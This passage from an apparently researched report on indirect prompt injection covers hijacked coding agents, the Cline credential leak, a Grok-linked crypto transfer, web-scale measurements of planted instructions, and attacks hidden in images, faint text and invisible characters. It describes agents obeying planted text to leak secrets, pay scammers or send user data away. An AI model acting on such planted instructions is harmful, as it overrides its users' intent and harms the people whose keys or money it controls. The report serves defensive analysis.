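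The first two agents started automatically when the text arrived. Copilot needed a person to assign it the issue. This is a real obstacle, but a project member has no particular reason not to assign an issue that looks like an ordinary bug report.

All three companies confirmed the findings, and their responses differed:

| Company | Reward | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the problem critical and blocked one of the tools the agent could use |
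| Google | $1,337 | Added warnings to the agent's standing instructions |
| GitHub | $500 | Classified it as a known limitation of the design |

Guan was not satisfied with any of this. The Google agent still has the same tools, so an attacker who gets past the new warnings can do as much damage as before. Guan thought the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different text, but didn't attempt a full bypass after the fix. Anthropic had removed one tool from the agent but left others that it didn't need for a security review.

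Guan also argued that the injection "is not a bug", because the agent's purpose is to read contributions from strangers. Guan seems right that the agent must read them, but it doesn't follow that it must do so on a machine with the project's keys. Guan also criticizes the design for putting the contributions and the keys together.

The researchers called their method "Comment and Control", a pun on command and control. They mostly demonstrated one-time steering. The stolen secret is the more lasting problem because the attacker can keep using it without the agent. SecurityWeek reports no theft from a real project by this method, but another group of developers had already suffered something very similar.

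### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant whose makers counted five million installations by early 2026. On 21 December 2025, they added an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort issues opened on the project's GitHub page. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent could run commands while handling it. The company confirms in its *Postmortem* (2026) that this allowed a stranger to redirect the agent through an issue's title.

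The agent was permitted to read the project's code and write in issues, but not to change the code or publish a release. An attacker who controlled the agent could still get around those limits and reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the problem and reported it privately on 1 January. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) lists three more attempts to reach the company over the next five weeks, by email and by a direct message to its chief executive, none of which led it to address the report. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

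By then someone else had probably got in. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) describes recovering a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown user had opened the issue on 28 January, closed it about five minutes later and changed its title to "user error". The original title closely followed a test that Khan had run on a separate copy of the project, which had been publicly visible for weeks.

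Cline tried to replace all its publishing credentials after Khan's announcement, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the public registry where developers download JavaScript software. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials, and passed the warning on to Cline. The next day Cline replied that it had replaced everything. It had also checked its past releases, including all 41 versions published on npm during the exposure period, and found none that it hadn't authorised.

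At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving credential to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool. The program was unchanged, but anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, an unrelated, then-popular AI agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right credential. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the official advisory, the company also changed how it publishes to npm so releases no longer depend on that kind of stored credential. Cline's extensions for code editors were not affected.

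The Hacker News (2026), citing the security company StepSecurity, reported that developers downloaded the unauthorised version about 4,000 times. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs judged the overall impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the release installed it without starting its background service. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) records that Cline found no evidence that anyone's data had been exposed.

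The primary sources confirm the vulnerability, the exposed credential and the unauthorised release. The link between the January issue and the February release is less certain. Khan saw signs in Cline's build records that someone had tampered with its release process around the start of February, but couldn't tell whether the intruder had got in through the issue-sorting agent, which Khan considered the most obvious route. Bargury is confident that the intruder did, and thinks it was probably a bug hunter making a point, partly because the same account had recently probed a test project that another company had set up for bug hunters. The choice of harmless software also fits that explanation.

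Bargury also disputes the advisory's low severity rating and considers the severity as high as it gets. The low rating fits what the release did to the developers who installed it. But they were lucky, because the attacker could have put something much worse in it, and Bargury's assessment fits that potential harm.

### A post that moved money

On 4 May 2026, a user on X got Grok to take part in a cryptocurrency transfer. Grok's X account had a wallet with Bankr, a trading service whose bot, Bankrbot, takes orders through posts. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's account alone controlled it, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. A public post by Grok could therefore, in effect, authorize a payment.

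The attacker first got round a limit on what the wallet could do, then got Grok to relay an instruction to Bankrbot. Bankrbot sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, which OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values at between $150,000 and $200,000. The recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon afterwards, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026).

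Anyone on X could write to Grok, so the attacker needed no special access to begin. About 80% of the money later came back to Bankr, and the rest was still in dispute when BeInCrypto reported on it. The incident database records the return of funds but no repair to either system.

Each bot's action would have been harmless by itself. Grok repeated what a user asked it to repeat, and Bankrbot carried out an order from the account that controlled the wallet. Like the botnets of 2009, Bankrbot had a rule about whose orders to accept, but the rule gave no protection once a stranger could choose what the authorised account posted.

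### What the agent could reach

Across these cases, the damage depended more on what the agent was allowed to do than on how clever the post was. The closest to a direct comparison is Grok, which recited a haiku in response to a post on X in February 2025 and gave away at least $150,000 in response to another in May 2026. The model had changed in between, and the second attacker went to more trouble, but the second attack could not have worked on a chatbot without access to a wallet.

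The Columbia experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers varied their Reddit posts and found that the simplest worked best. These had no pictures and gave the agent hardly any reason to visit the site. Much the same approach then got the agent to leak a card number, run a program or write a fraudulent email, depending on the task the site set and what the researchers had given the agent to work with. The remoteli.io bot was at least as easy to redirect, but it could only tweet.

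The wording of an attack still matters because it determines whether the agent obeys. It will probably matter more as models get better at ignoring crude instructions. Attackers may also be more skilled than published cases suggest, since clumsy attacks are easier to find. An agent's permissions limit the damage from any attack that succeeds, provided the owner knows what those permissions are. Cline's maintainers had given their agent only limited rights over the project, but someone who took it over could reach more than those settings indicated.

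Google's fix left its agent with the same tools, and Anthropic's removed only one. Cline removed its agent altogether, but the unauthorised release still went out eight days later because whoever published it had a working credential and no longer needed the agent.

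## How often ordinary web pages carry hidden instructions

Each of the cases above was publicised by someone, usually a researcher or an amused user, so they are a poor guide to how common planted instructions are. Measuring that requires searching a very large number of pages not selected for looking suspicious. Khodayari and colleagues, the source of the earlier figure for hidden text, published such a search in April 2026, and several companies published their own the same year.

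### One page in 124,000

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, collected afresh every month. Khodayari and colleagues took about half of the October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Running a language model over that many pages would have cost too much, so they searched for phrases that suggest hidden instructions. They gathered phrases from earlier research and published attacks, then substituted synonyms to bring the total to 3,963. Many were ways of telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions.

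The search produced 27,860 matches. Two reviewers judged similar matches as a group and threw out tutorials, news articles and anything else that only discussed such instructions. They confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

The researchers did not manually check matches in HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers don't display. They counted all of these matches as genuine because ordinary headers have no reason to contain such phrases. This seems reasonable, but headers from site operators make up about 45% of the confirmed total, so much of that total was never checked manually.

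The researchers also used Censys and Shodan, search engines that scan internet addresses directly and can find even servers that no website links to. This brought the total to 15,387 instances on 2,042 hosts. The extra instances help show what people plant and where, but not how often, because the researchers retrieved only those Censys and Shodan pages that already matched a phrase.

Only 54 templates account for 95% of the 15,387 instances. One template, an instruction for the model to repeat a fixed string forever, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of all hosts in the combined data. Several others appear hundreds of times on a single site.

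A later search of headers alone also found few injection attempts. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study for the security company Signals Corps, examined 217 million responses from the September 2026 crawl. It found 7,959 sites that sent a header written for AI systems, but nearly all of these headers pointed to another resource, such as a file meant for AI readers. Only 30 sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those attempts were pranks.

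### Mostly the sites' own operators

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the Common Crawl instances by who had introduced them:

| Who planted the text | Instances | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors, such as people posting job adverts | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, in comments and posts | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

Comments and posts account for 1.8% of instances but 28% of hosts (81 of 285). The shares differ because an operator can add a line to a server's settings and send it out with every page, so one decision may produce hundreds of instances, while a comment usually produces one or two. The 1.8% describes what a program would encounter reading the archive page by page, while the 28% is closer to the share of these sites where somebody had tried using a comment or post.

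In the combined data, 8,894 instances of hidden instructions are meant to disrupt the AI system that reads them, mostly by making it output junk such as random numbers. Another 4,093 are meant to protect content by forbidding AI systems to reuse personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 are meant to identify bots. For example, an employer might hide a line in a job advert telling any AI to include a particular phrase in the application, then look for that phrase. Some pages also include instructions to contact an outside address, which reveals that the AI obeyed.

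Fewer of the instructions were written for profit. The researchers found 1,521 attempts to manipulate a reputation by promoting a product, demanding a good review or getting a page cited as the authority on its subject. In 48 cases, the text praised a job candidate to any system screening applications. Only 13 instances, on ten hosts, were attempts to extract secrets. The paper has no category for payments. In 2,632 instances, the researchers could tell that the text was meant to override the model's task but not why.

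These categories overlap because the researchers could give one instance several labels. They class disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have text under both labels for the totals to add up. This makes sense if many site owners try to stop scrapers (programs that copy web content in bulk) from using their work by making them output nonsense. Calling all 8,894 cases of disruption "attacks" would be misleading, because many seem to come from annoyed bloggers.

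The paper reports that 99% of the instances explicitly instruct the model to drop its current task. The search must have produced much of this result, because it looked for phrases that give this instruction. It would rarely have matched subtler text, so the 99% figure is little evidence of how often people use subtler methods.

### How long the text had been there

Khodayari and colleagues checked earlier copies of the same pages in the Internet Archive to find out how old the planted text was. Of the pages with a usable copy, 93% already contained planted instructions three months before the October 2025 crawl, 77% six months before and 66% a year before.

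These figures give the age of the instructions still present in October 2025. Pages that had lost their instructions before then never entered the sample, so the figures don't show that two-thirds of planted instructions last a year. In January 2026, the researchers revisited the pages where the text was part of the displayed HTML, the code that browsers turn into a visible page. Of these 4,608 instances, about a third had gone. Some had been in job listings that had closed or forms that had changed, though a few sites may have shown the researchers' automated browser something different.

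The archive check recorded only whether a page contained any planted instructions at each date. It did not record whether anyone had edited them between visits, which would be useful to know when assessing standing control. Khodayari and colleagues describe most of what they found as fixed text, which fits a notice to scrapers better than standing control.

### Whether models obeyed

The researchers then tested whether the planted text had any effect. They randomly chose 100 different prompts from their collection, took a page containing each one, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received four versions of every page, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of summarising the page.

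The version of the page made a large difference:

| Version of the page | Model followed the instruction | Model gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The three smallest models followed 8% of the instructions when reading plain text, the highest rate in the study. The other groups of models followed 2.4% to 3.4% of the instructions in plain text and very few in the other versions.

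Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to the information that conversion to plain text removes. If a page contains a sentence in type too small to see, a model reading the HTML also gets the code that shrinks it, which is a fairly good clue that the page's author was hiding the sentence from people. Plain text omits that code, so the model has only the wording to judge by.

The rates for the longer versions are low partly because HTML and full responses were sometimes too long for the models to process. But these failures can't explain most of the gap. Excluding them raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, and the snapshots had few failures. The 3.9% rate for plain text may also be too low. Headers aren't part of a page's text, so the plain-text version would have left out any of the 100 prompts that came from headers.

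Page structure also helps a model spot planted instructions mainly when the text is hidden. A visible comment looks much the same in a page's code as the harmless comments around it, so the code would give a model little reason to suspect it. The researchers don't report separate results for visible instructions, which would have been a more useful comparison for someone worried about posts and comments.

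The closed-source models flagged the planted text in 25% of trials, compared with 5% for the small models. In six trials, a model flagged the instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

Together, the two sets of results suggest that an agent reading random pages as plain text would follow a planted instruction about once in every three million pages. The usual effect would be a spoiled summary. The estimate is rough because the count of planted instructions is a minimum and agents don't choose pages at random. Planted text was rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains than on obscure ones, although job and shopping sites had higher rates even among popular domains.

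The trials measured only what the models wrote. An agent with tools might have ignored the same text or done something worse with it, and much depends on what its user has told it. In October 2026, Andrews exposed three Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to test headers. By default, the models found the headers and didn't act on them. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in seven of nine runs. This was a small test, but many people might give an agent such a request without thinking of it as a risk.

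### Pages that asked for money

Security companies reported more serious attempts. In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks described cases from its own monitoring data. Google and the security company Forcepoint followed in April with "back-to-back reports", according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The Forcepoint report was Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* came out that summer.

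| Report | Where it looked | What it found | Cases that sought money from agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Its own monitoring data | Twelve example pages and a scam advert | Four of the twelve pages |
| Google | Several monthly editions of Common Crawl | Pranks, guidance, self-promotion, deterrents and a few malicious pages | None described |
| Sewani | Live websites, using four phrases | Ten pages | Two |
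| Zscaler | Malicious websites it had observed | Two campaigns | One |

Some entries in the table overlap, so adding them up would overcount. Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint both report the same page, which tells an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Palo Alto Networks also reports a page that pushes agents to buy running shoes, and that page is also on Zscaler's list of sites linked to a single scammer. The other three cases are two requests for donations and a page that tries to sign the agent's user up for a paid plan. The seven entries in the last column therefore come from at most five operators.

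Google ran the largest search, and its results were the least alarming. It searched for common phrases in editions of 2 to 3 billion pages each, used its Gemini model to assess whether each match was out of place on its page, and then had people check the results. Most matches came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. Some of the real instructions came from website owners who wanted AI summaries to include useful context. One site tried to lure agents to a page of text that never finished loading. The few pages aimed at stealing data or deleting files looked mostly like experiments or pranks by individual authors.

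Google found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no counts. The increase could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300, so it's hard to know how much weight the figure deserves.

The security companies see more danger in similar material. Palo Alto Networks classifies 14.2% of its detections as attempts to destroy data, its most severe category, but it rates severity by the action requested, not by whether any agent would carry it out. Google saw comparable text and thought it unlikely to work. One copyright notice tells AI systems not to answer questions about a page. Sewani describes it as a denial-of-service attack, while Khodayari and colleagues would probably have classified it as content protection.

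Some of the supposed thefts may not be thefts either. One of Sewani's cases asks for an API key, a password that lets software use a service. The same text tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the thing players look for in hacking competitions, so the page may well be part of a puzzle. The $5,000 request may be serious, as Sewani concludes from its exact sum and detailed steps, but a prankster could have included the same details.

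In December 2025, Palo Alto Networks found a scam advert for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI system that reviews adverts to approve it. This case is harder to explain away because the planted text clearly served a fraud on human customers, and the seller had put in real effort. However, the company knew of no confirmed case of such an attack getting past an ad-checking system in actual use.

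The payment scam that Zscaler reported was aimed at coding agents. Its operator built a website that posed as a software library's documentation and filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help might find it. In hidden text, the operator told the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence. Human visitors could see the same offer on the page and pay by card or cryptocurrency. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each of which linked to a similar website.

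Zscaler then built an agent that could browse and pay, and tried it on the site with 26 models. Four of them paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used no real money. To see how bad the result could get, Zscaler set no spending limit and told the agent to decide which tools to use. The company doesn't say how many times it ran each model, and a model that refused once might have paid on another try.

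Four models out of 26 is 15%, but this can't be compared directly with the much lower rates in the summary test, which are shares of trials rather than models. Still, the licence offer was probably more persuasive than most of the text on ordinary pages. It presented a payment as the next step in the agent's work, rather than asking the agent to abandon that work and print random numbers. Li and colleagues' Reddit posts similarly presented a visit to their fake shop as part of the user's request.

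It is unclear whether any real agent paid. Zscaler found that the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the site asked for, and Zscaler thought they might have come from earlier scams. A Zscaler director told SC Media that the low price might be deliberate, to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. That is plausible, but a test with no spending limit couldn't check it.

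The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to get AI systems to recommend the fake site as the official one. When Zscaler gave the 26 models the real site as well, none accepted the fake. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web sources but not the real address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when given only the fake page. Checking a page against a source known to be genuine seems to help a lot, although an agent looking for an unfamiliar software library may not have such a source.

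By August, Underhill (2026) had reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents this way. The scam advert and the fake licences were already strong evidence that some criminals are interested. None of these reports shows that a criminal had yet made money from an agent, although Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Zscaler all sell protection against such attacks and would have had good reason to publicise a victim.

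### What the searches say about posts and comments

A phrase search finds only the wordings on its list. Khodayari and colleagues say their search may miss instructions that are implied, disguised, written in other languages or placed inside images, and they present their count as a minimum. This limitation matters most for instructions that look like a routine step in the agent's work, because they can easily avoid every phrase on the list.

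A site can also show agents a different page from the one it shows everyone else, including Common Crawl. Andrews found 139 sites that sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot. Andrews doesn't accuse these sites of hiding anything, but a site would have to identify agents before it could show them different content.

The biggest gap is social media. Google says Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or block crawlers, which leaves out most content from X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Google has observed prompt injections on social media and is saving them for a separate study. The search by Khodayari and colleagues has the same gap because it relies mainly on the same archive. Their 220 instances in comments and posts therefore come largely from the smaller forums, blogs and comment sections that a crawler can reach. Grok's haiku and the cryptocurrency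 transfer both started with posts on X that a search of this kind would probably have missed.

Crawls can also miss instructions that are posted only briefly. A monthly crawl would have recorded the original title of the suspicious issue on Cline's GitHub page only if it had visited in the few minutes before the author changed it. Someone attacking a particular agent has good reason to remove the instructions afterwards, while a notice to scrapers can stay up for a year without harming its author, so the searches are better at finding notices than attacks.

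The 1.8% is a share of the planted text that the researchers found, so it is not evidence that few posts and comments contain instructions for AI. The researchers did not count the harmless comments on the same pages, which means the study gives no rate per comment, even for the sites it covered. It shows only that people had planted such text in comments or posts on at least 81 sites by October 2025.

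The only rate for posts comes from Moltbook, an unusual source because it is a social network for AI agents. In *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a paper by a master's student, Keane (2026) classed 13,799 of 137,014 Moltbook items, or about 10%, as injections. An earlier sample of 47,735 items contained 4,209 injections. Keane gives the rate for that sample as 18.85%, but those counts give 8.8%, so the percentage is either wrong or based on a smaller set of items. Keane also notes the effect of a single agent on the results, which shows how much one busy account can change such a rate. Moltbook's agents write for other agents, so text that gives orders to AI is much less out of place there than under a recipe or a news story.

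## Instructions carried in images and invisible characters

A search for written phrases, such as Google's, misses an instruction that appears only in a picture. Many agents now work from screenshots, so their models also process any picture in a stranger's post. Planted text can also consist of invisible characters. In both cases, a person viewing the page may notice nothing.

### Why a person and a model get different content

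A model receives a picture as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. This grid may differ from the one a person sees, because software often shrinks a large picture first to save computing, calculating each pixel of the small version from several pixels of the large one. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) compares this to copying the pattern on a moving ribbon by grabbing at it at regular intervals. If the pattern changes faster than the hand can grab, the copy may look completely different from the original.

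Even when a person and a model receive the same image, they don't take the same things from it. People overlook words that are almost the colour of the background, but the pixel values the model receives still differ. Someone can also change many pixels, each by too little to notice, so that together the changes push the model towards a different output. Researchers have studied such images, called adversarial examples, for more than a decade. These images needn't contain any words, so enlarging one or raising its contrast may reveal nothing to read.

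Text can also contain characters that readers can't see. Computers store these as numbers, just like visible characters, and they have ordinary uses, such as joining the parts of an emoji. A program that passes the raw text to a model passes the invisible characters on too.

Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, in *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, sort hostile web content by the part of an agent's operation it targets:

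| Class of trap | Target |
|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning |
| Behavioural control | Action |
| Systemic | Groups of agents |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising the agent |

The content injection class includes images with concealed instructions, listed as "steganographic payloads", and instructions hidden in page code. Invisible characters have no entry of their own, but they fit the definition of the class, which covers differences between what software reads and what a person sees.

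The term "steganographic payloads" covers data that a program has to extract from a picture file, as with HAMMERTOSS and the 2018 memes. It also covers adversarial examples, where the model reacts to the picture itself.

### An altered picture in a feed

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested altered pictures on agents that operate a whole computer. Such an agent takes a screenshot, a program called a screen parser marks the buttons and text in it, and a model that handles both pictures and text decides what to click or type. The researchers altered a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, either part of the desktop wallpaper or the picture in a post on the social network Bluesky. They ran the tests in Microsoft's Windows Agent Arena with Meta's openly available Llama 3.2 Vision models.

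Each patch was meant to make the model output one of two sets of commands. One set opened a pornographic website, and the other overloaded the computer's memory. A trial counted as a success only if the model produced the whole set exactly.

A patch prepared for a single task and screen always worked on that pair, but it never worked once the rest of the screen changed. The researchers therefore prepared other patches on 12 tasks and 12 screens together, and tested them on 12 new tasks and 12 new screens. These were the results for the Bluesky post, with ranges covering the two sets of commands:

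| What differed from the preparation | Success when the model always chose its likeliest output | Success when it chose with some randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 90–92% |
| New tasks and screens | 100% | 75–84% |
| New tasks, screens and screen parser | 62–98% | 29–71% |
| New screens, reached partway through a new task | 42–67% | 38–45% |

These rates assume that the altered post is the first one in the feed. For the last row, the agent browsed to Bluesky by itself, and the researchers then inserted the patch into the screenshots. They did not upload the patch, which could matter because social networks usually recompress pictures, and Aichberger and colleagues list recompression as a defence that might weaken a patch.

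The researchers prepared one wallpaper patch for three Llama models at once, and report that it worked on those models in at least nine out of ten cases. It failed on a fourth model, which they had left out, although it made the planned commands slightly more likely. The fourth model was the version of the largest Llama without the extra training to follow instructions, and the patch had worked on the version with that training. If a patch can fail on a model this similar, someone who posts one has to know which model will see it and needs a copy of that model to prepare it on.

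A patch is also an awkward way to keep giving an agent new orders. It encodes one set of commands, and preparing a patch that worked across tasks and screens took tens of thousands of rounds of adjustment. Someone posting text can change an order by retyping it. The researchers point out that a patch could send the agent to a website with further instructions, which its owner could edit as easily as any other page. They also suggest that hijacked agents could spread the picture by reposting it, but left that for future work.

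### Changing what the model recognises

An attacker who only wants to influence an agent's choice does not need a set of commands. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, altered a single image on a page, such as a product thumbnail, so that an agent would select that item over its competitors. They tested four agent configurations and six models on 2,250 tasks covering 13 public websites and a test environment. On average, the agent took the intended action in 91.9% of cases.

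Han and colleagues counted only what the browser did. By that measure, the best earlier attack they retested succeeded 17.4% of the time, which suggests that studies that check only the model's output can overstate an attacker's control. They tested their own attack under favourable conditions, with full access to the model and the agent's code while preparing the pictures. They report that the pictures also had some effect on models they had not used in preparation. Three existing defences did little, and stronger ones reduced the success rate only by making the agent considerably worse at its ordinary work.

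*MIRAGE* (2026), another study of altered patches on web pages, describes a trade-off in which patches that are harder for people to notice are less likely to work on a model their makers couldn't inspect. This may explain part of the difficulty.

Attacks that make a model misrecognise a picture transfer much more easily from one model to another. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used only basic techniques to prepare pictures on publicly available image models. They then showed the pictures to commercial systems whose workings they didn't know, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make six models mistake one person for another or accept a picture they should have rejected, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. The researchers also got a model to recommend a particular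 luxury watch from a row of three.

Newer models don't seem safer in this respect. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, again using images prepared on other models.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues explain that altering a picture so that a model misrecognises it is different from hiding instructions in it. Different models pick out basic visual features in similar ways, so a picture that makes one model see the wrong person will often do the same to another. But the picture contains no instruction, and the model only reports what it wrongly recognises, which limits what an attacker can achieve. Such a picture would not, for example, make a model with access to the news name a living celebrity when a user asks who died today. Misrecognition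 could lead a shopping agent to buy an attacker's product, but it couldn't give the agent a new task.

### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

The resizing attack needs no access to the model. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated it on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The user uploaded a picture that looked harmless at full size. When the software shrank the picture, instructions that the model could read appeared in it, and the agent sent the user's Google Calendar data to an attacker's email address.

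The agent didn't ask for confirmation because the researchers used the default configuration for its connection to an outside service, and that configuration approved every action automatically. Without that setting, the user could have refused.

The attack also worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Google's developer service Vertex AI Studio and the agent Genspark. The company reports no success rates. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture rather than the one the model received, so even a careful user would have checked the wrong one.

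Trail of Bits had to work out how each system shrank pictures before choosing an attack to match, so a picture made for one system may show nothing unusual when another system shrinks it. Once the picture has shrunk in the intended way, its instructions are ordinary readable text. Replacing the model would not remove them, and the new model would have to recognise that it shouldn't obey them.

Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, reported that an attack that adapted to the target system succeeded 84.5% of the time across a range of downscaling factors, compared with 32.1% for fixed images. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) notes that researchers evaluate most image attacks at only one size. Those results may not hold when a website or an agent resizes the image.

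Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users exactly what the model receives. A preview would help someone who uploads an image by hand, but it would do little for an agent that scrolls through a feed while its owner is asleep. For that agent, the company's other recommendation seems more useful, which is to require confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

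### Text too faint to notice

Faint text is a simpler method, and it seems to work on almost any model that reads pictures. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, studied agents that operate Android phones. They overlaid a sentence on the screen at five levels of faintness and tested whether six models could read it, with 20 trials for each combination. The models read it in 596 of 600 trials. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V never missed it, while Qwen3-VL-Plus and the small phone model AutoGLM-Phone missed it four times between them. The researchers did not have to tailor the text to any of the models.

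However, the sentence was a neutral test phrase, and a trial succeeded if the model could read it, so the 596 successes do not measure how often an agent would obey such text. The researchers also placed a command in the corners of the screen image, which the phone's rounded display cuts off. All five agent programs they tested (AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA) recognised the command, but this test also measured only whether they could read it.

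In one demonstration, a user asked AppAgent to send a message. While carrying out the request, the agent followed planted text and ran a harmless command on the PC that controlled the phone.

All of these tests required a malicious app on the victim's phone. Zhang, Xie and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead spread altered pictures through messaging apps or social media, but they report no trial of this. They propose raising the contrast of screenshots before the model reads them, and expect this to give only partial protection.

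Web pages can deliver faint text without a malicious app. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave described another attack on Comet, the Perplexity browser that had earlier followed instructions in a Reddit comment. Comet let users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. If a picture on the page contained nearly invisible instructions, Comet followed them using its browser tools. A filter that checked only the page's text would have missed the instructions, because they first became text when Comet processed the screenshot. Brave published the details 20 days after reporting the attack to Perplexity, and its timeline records no fix.

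### Characters that no screen displays

Security researchers have documented since 2024 that several leading models can read invisible characters and follow instructions written in them, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026). The paper describes a benign use, in which a teacher hides text in an assignment to catch students who paste it into a chatbot and hand in the answer.

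In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) measured how often models obey invisible instructions. Each test was a trivia question with an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave 8,308 answers, some with a tool for running code and some with hints about the hidden text.

Without the tool or a hint, the models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, they followed it 0% to 11% of the time, depending on the model and the type of hidden text. With both, the rate reached 98% to 100% in the worst combinations, because the model could write a short program to decode the characters.

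The middle figure is the most relevant to agents on the public web, because many agents can run code, but a stranger who plants text on a page can't normally add a hint to the agent's standing instructions. Graves therefore treats the high rates as a measure of what models can decode. The effect also transferred poorly between different companies' models. With the code tool, GPT-5.2 almost never followed one type of hidden text that Claude Opus 4 obeyed every time it had a hint.

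### Three flags and a phishing campaign

The research on images consists of laboratory experiments and researchers' demonstrations on commercial products. None of these studies reports a criminal using an image to redirect an AI agent. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* quotes Franklin as saying that every type of trap has "documented proof-of-concept attacks", but a proof of concept shows only that an attack is possible. Franklin and colleagues also describe systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical than the others.

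Invisible characters, by contrast, have turned up in real messages in very large numbers. In September 2026, Microsoft described a rule it had written to find hidden instructions to AI in email. The first version flagged any message containing a character from a particular set of invisible characters. It kept flagging harmless messages, all of which contained the flag emoji for England, Scotland or Wales. Those emojis use the same invisible characters to record which flag to display.

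Microsoft excluded the flags. Most of the remaining hits were still harmless and came from email security systems, mailbox providers and researchers forwarding or testing such messages. The company treated these hits as a normal background level, so that a sudden rise would point to abuse.

On 9 February 2026, hits rose from roughly 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million. They peaked at 2.37 million in a day, and the volume stayed high for about three months. About 96% of the flagged messages came from a phishing campaign that offered business loans. Microsoft examined a sample and found no instructions to an AI system. The senders had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters wouldn't recognise them.

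Microsoft considers such characters a strong warning sign with few false alarms, which seems right for abuse in general. The rule did much worse at its original job of finding malicious AI instructions. Microsoft reports none among the hits, though the rule did find a campaign aimed at people and their spam filters. Microsoft also doesn't say how many harmless messages it scanned, so readers can't calculate a false alarm rate.

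Catching the phishing emails didn't depend on the rule being right about their purpose, either. Checks that ignored the invisible characters, such as the reputation of the sender and the links, flagged over 99% of the emails.

Microsoft also recommends removing invisible characters before an AI assistant reads an email, which avoids having to judge the sender's intent. Cleaning an image is harder because blurring or recompressing it may also make the agent worse at reading the screen. But Graves warns that removing every invisible character would break some emojis and text in several Indian scripts.

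## Agents that return to the same source for new instructions

Aichberger and colleagues suggested that an altered image could send an agent to a website for further instructions. Two demonstrations in early 2026 did roughly this, using planted text instead of an image. In both, one successful injection was enough to make an agent return for more instructions on its own.

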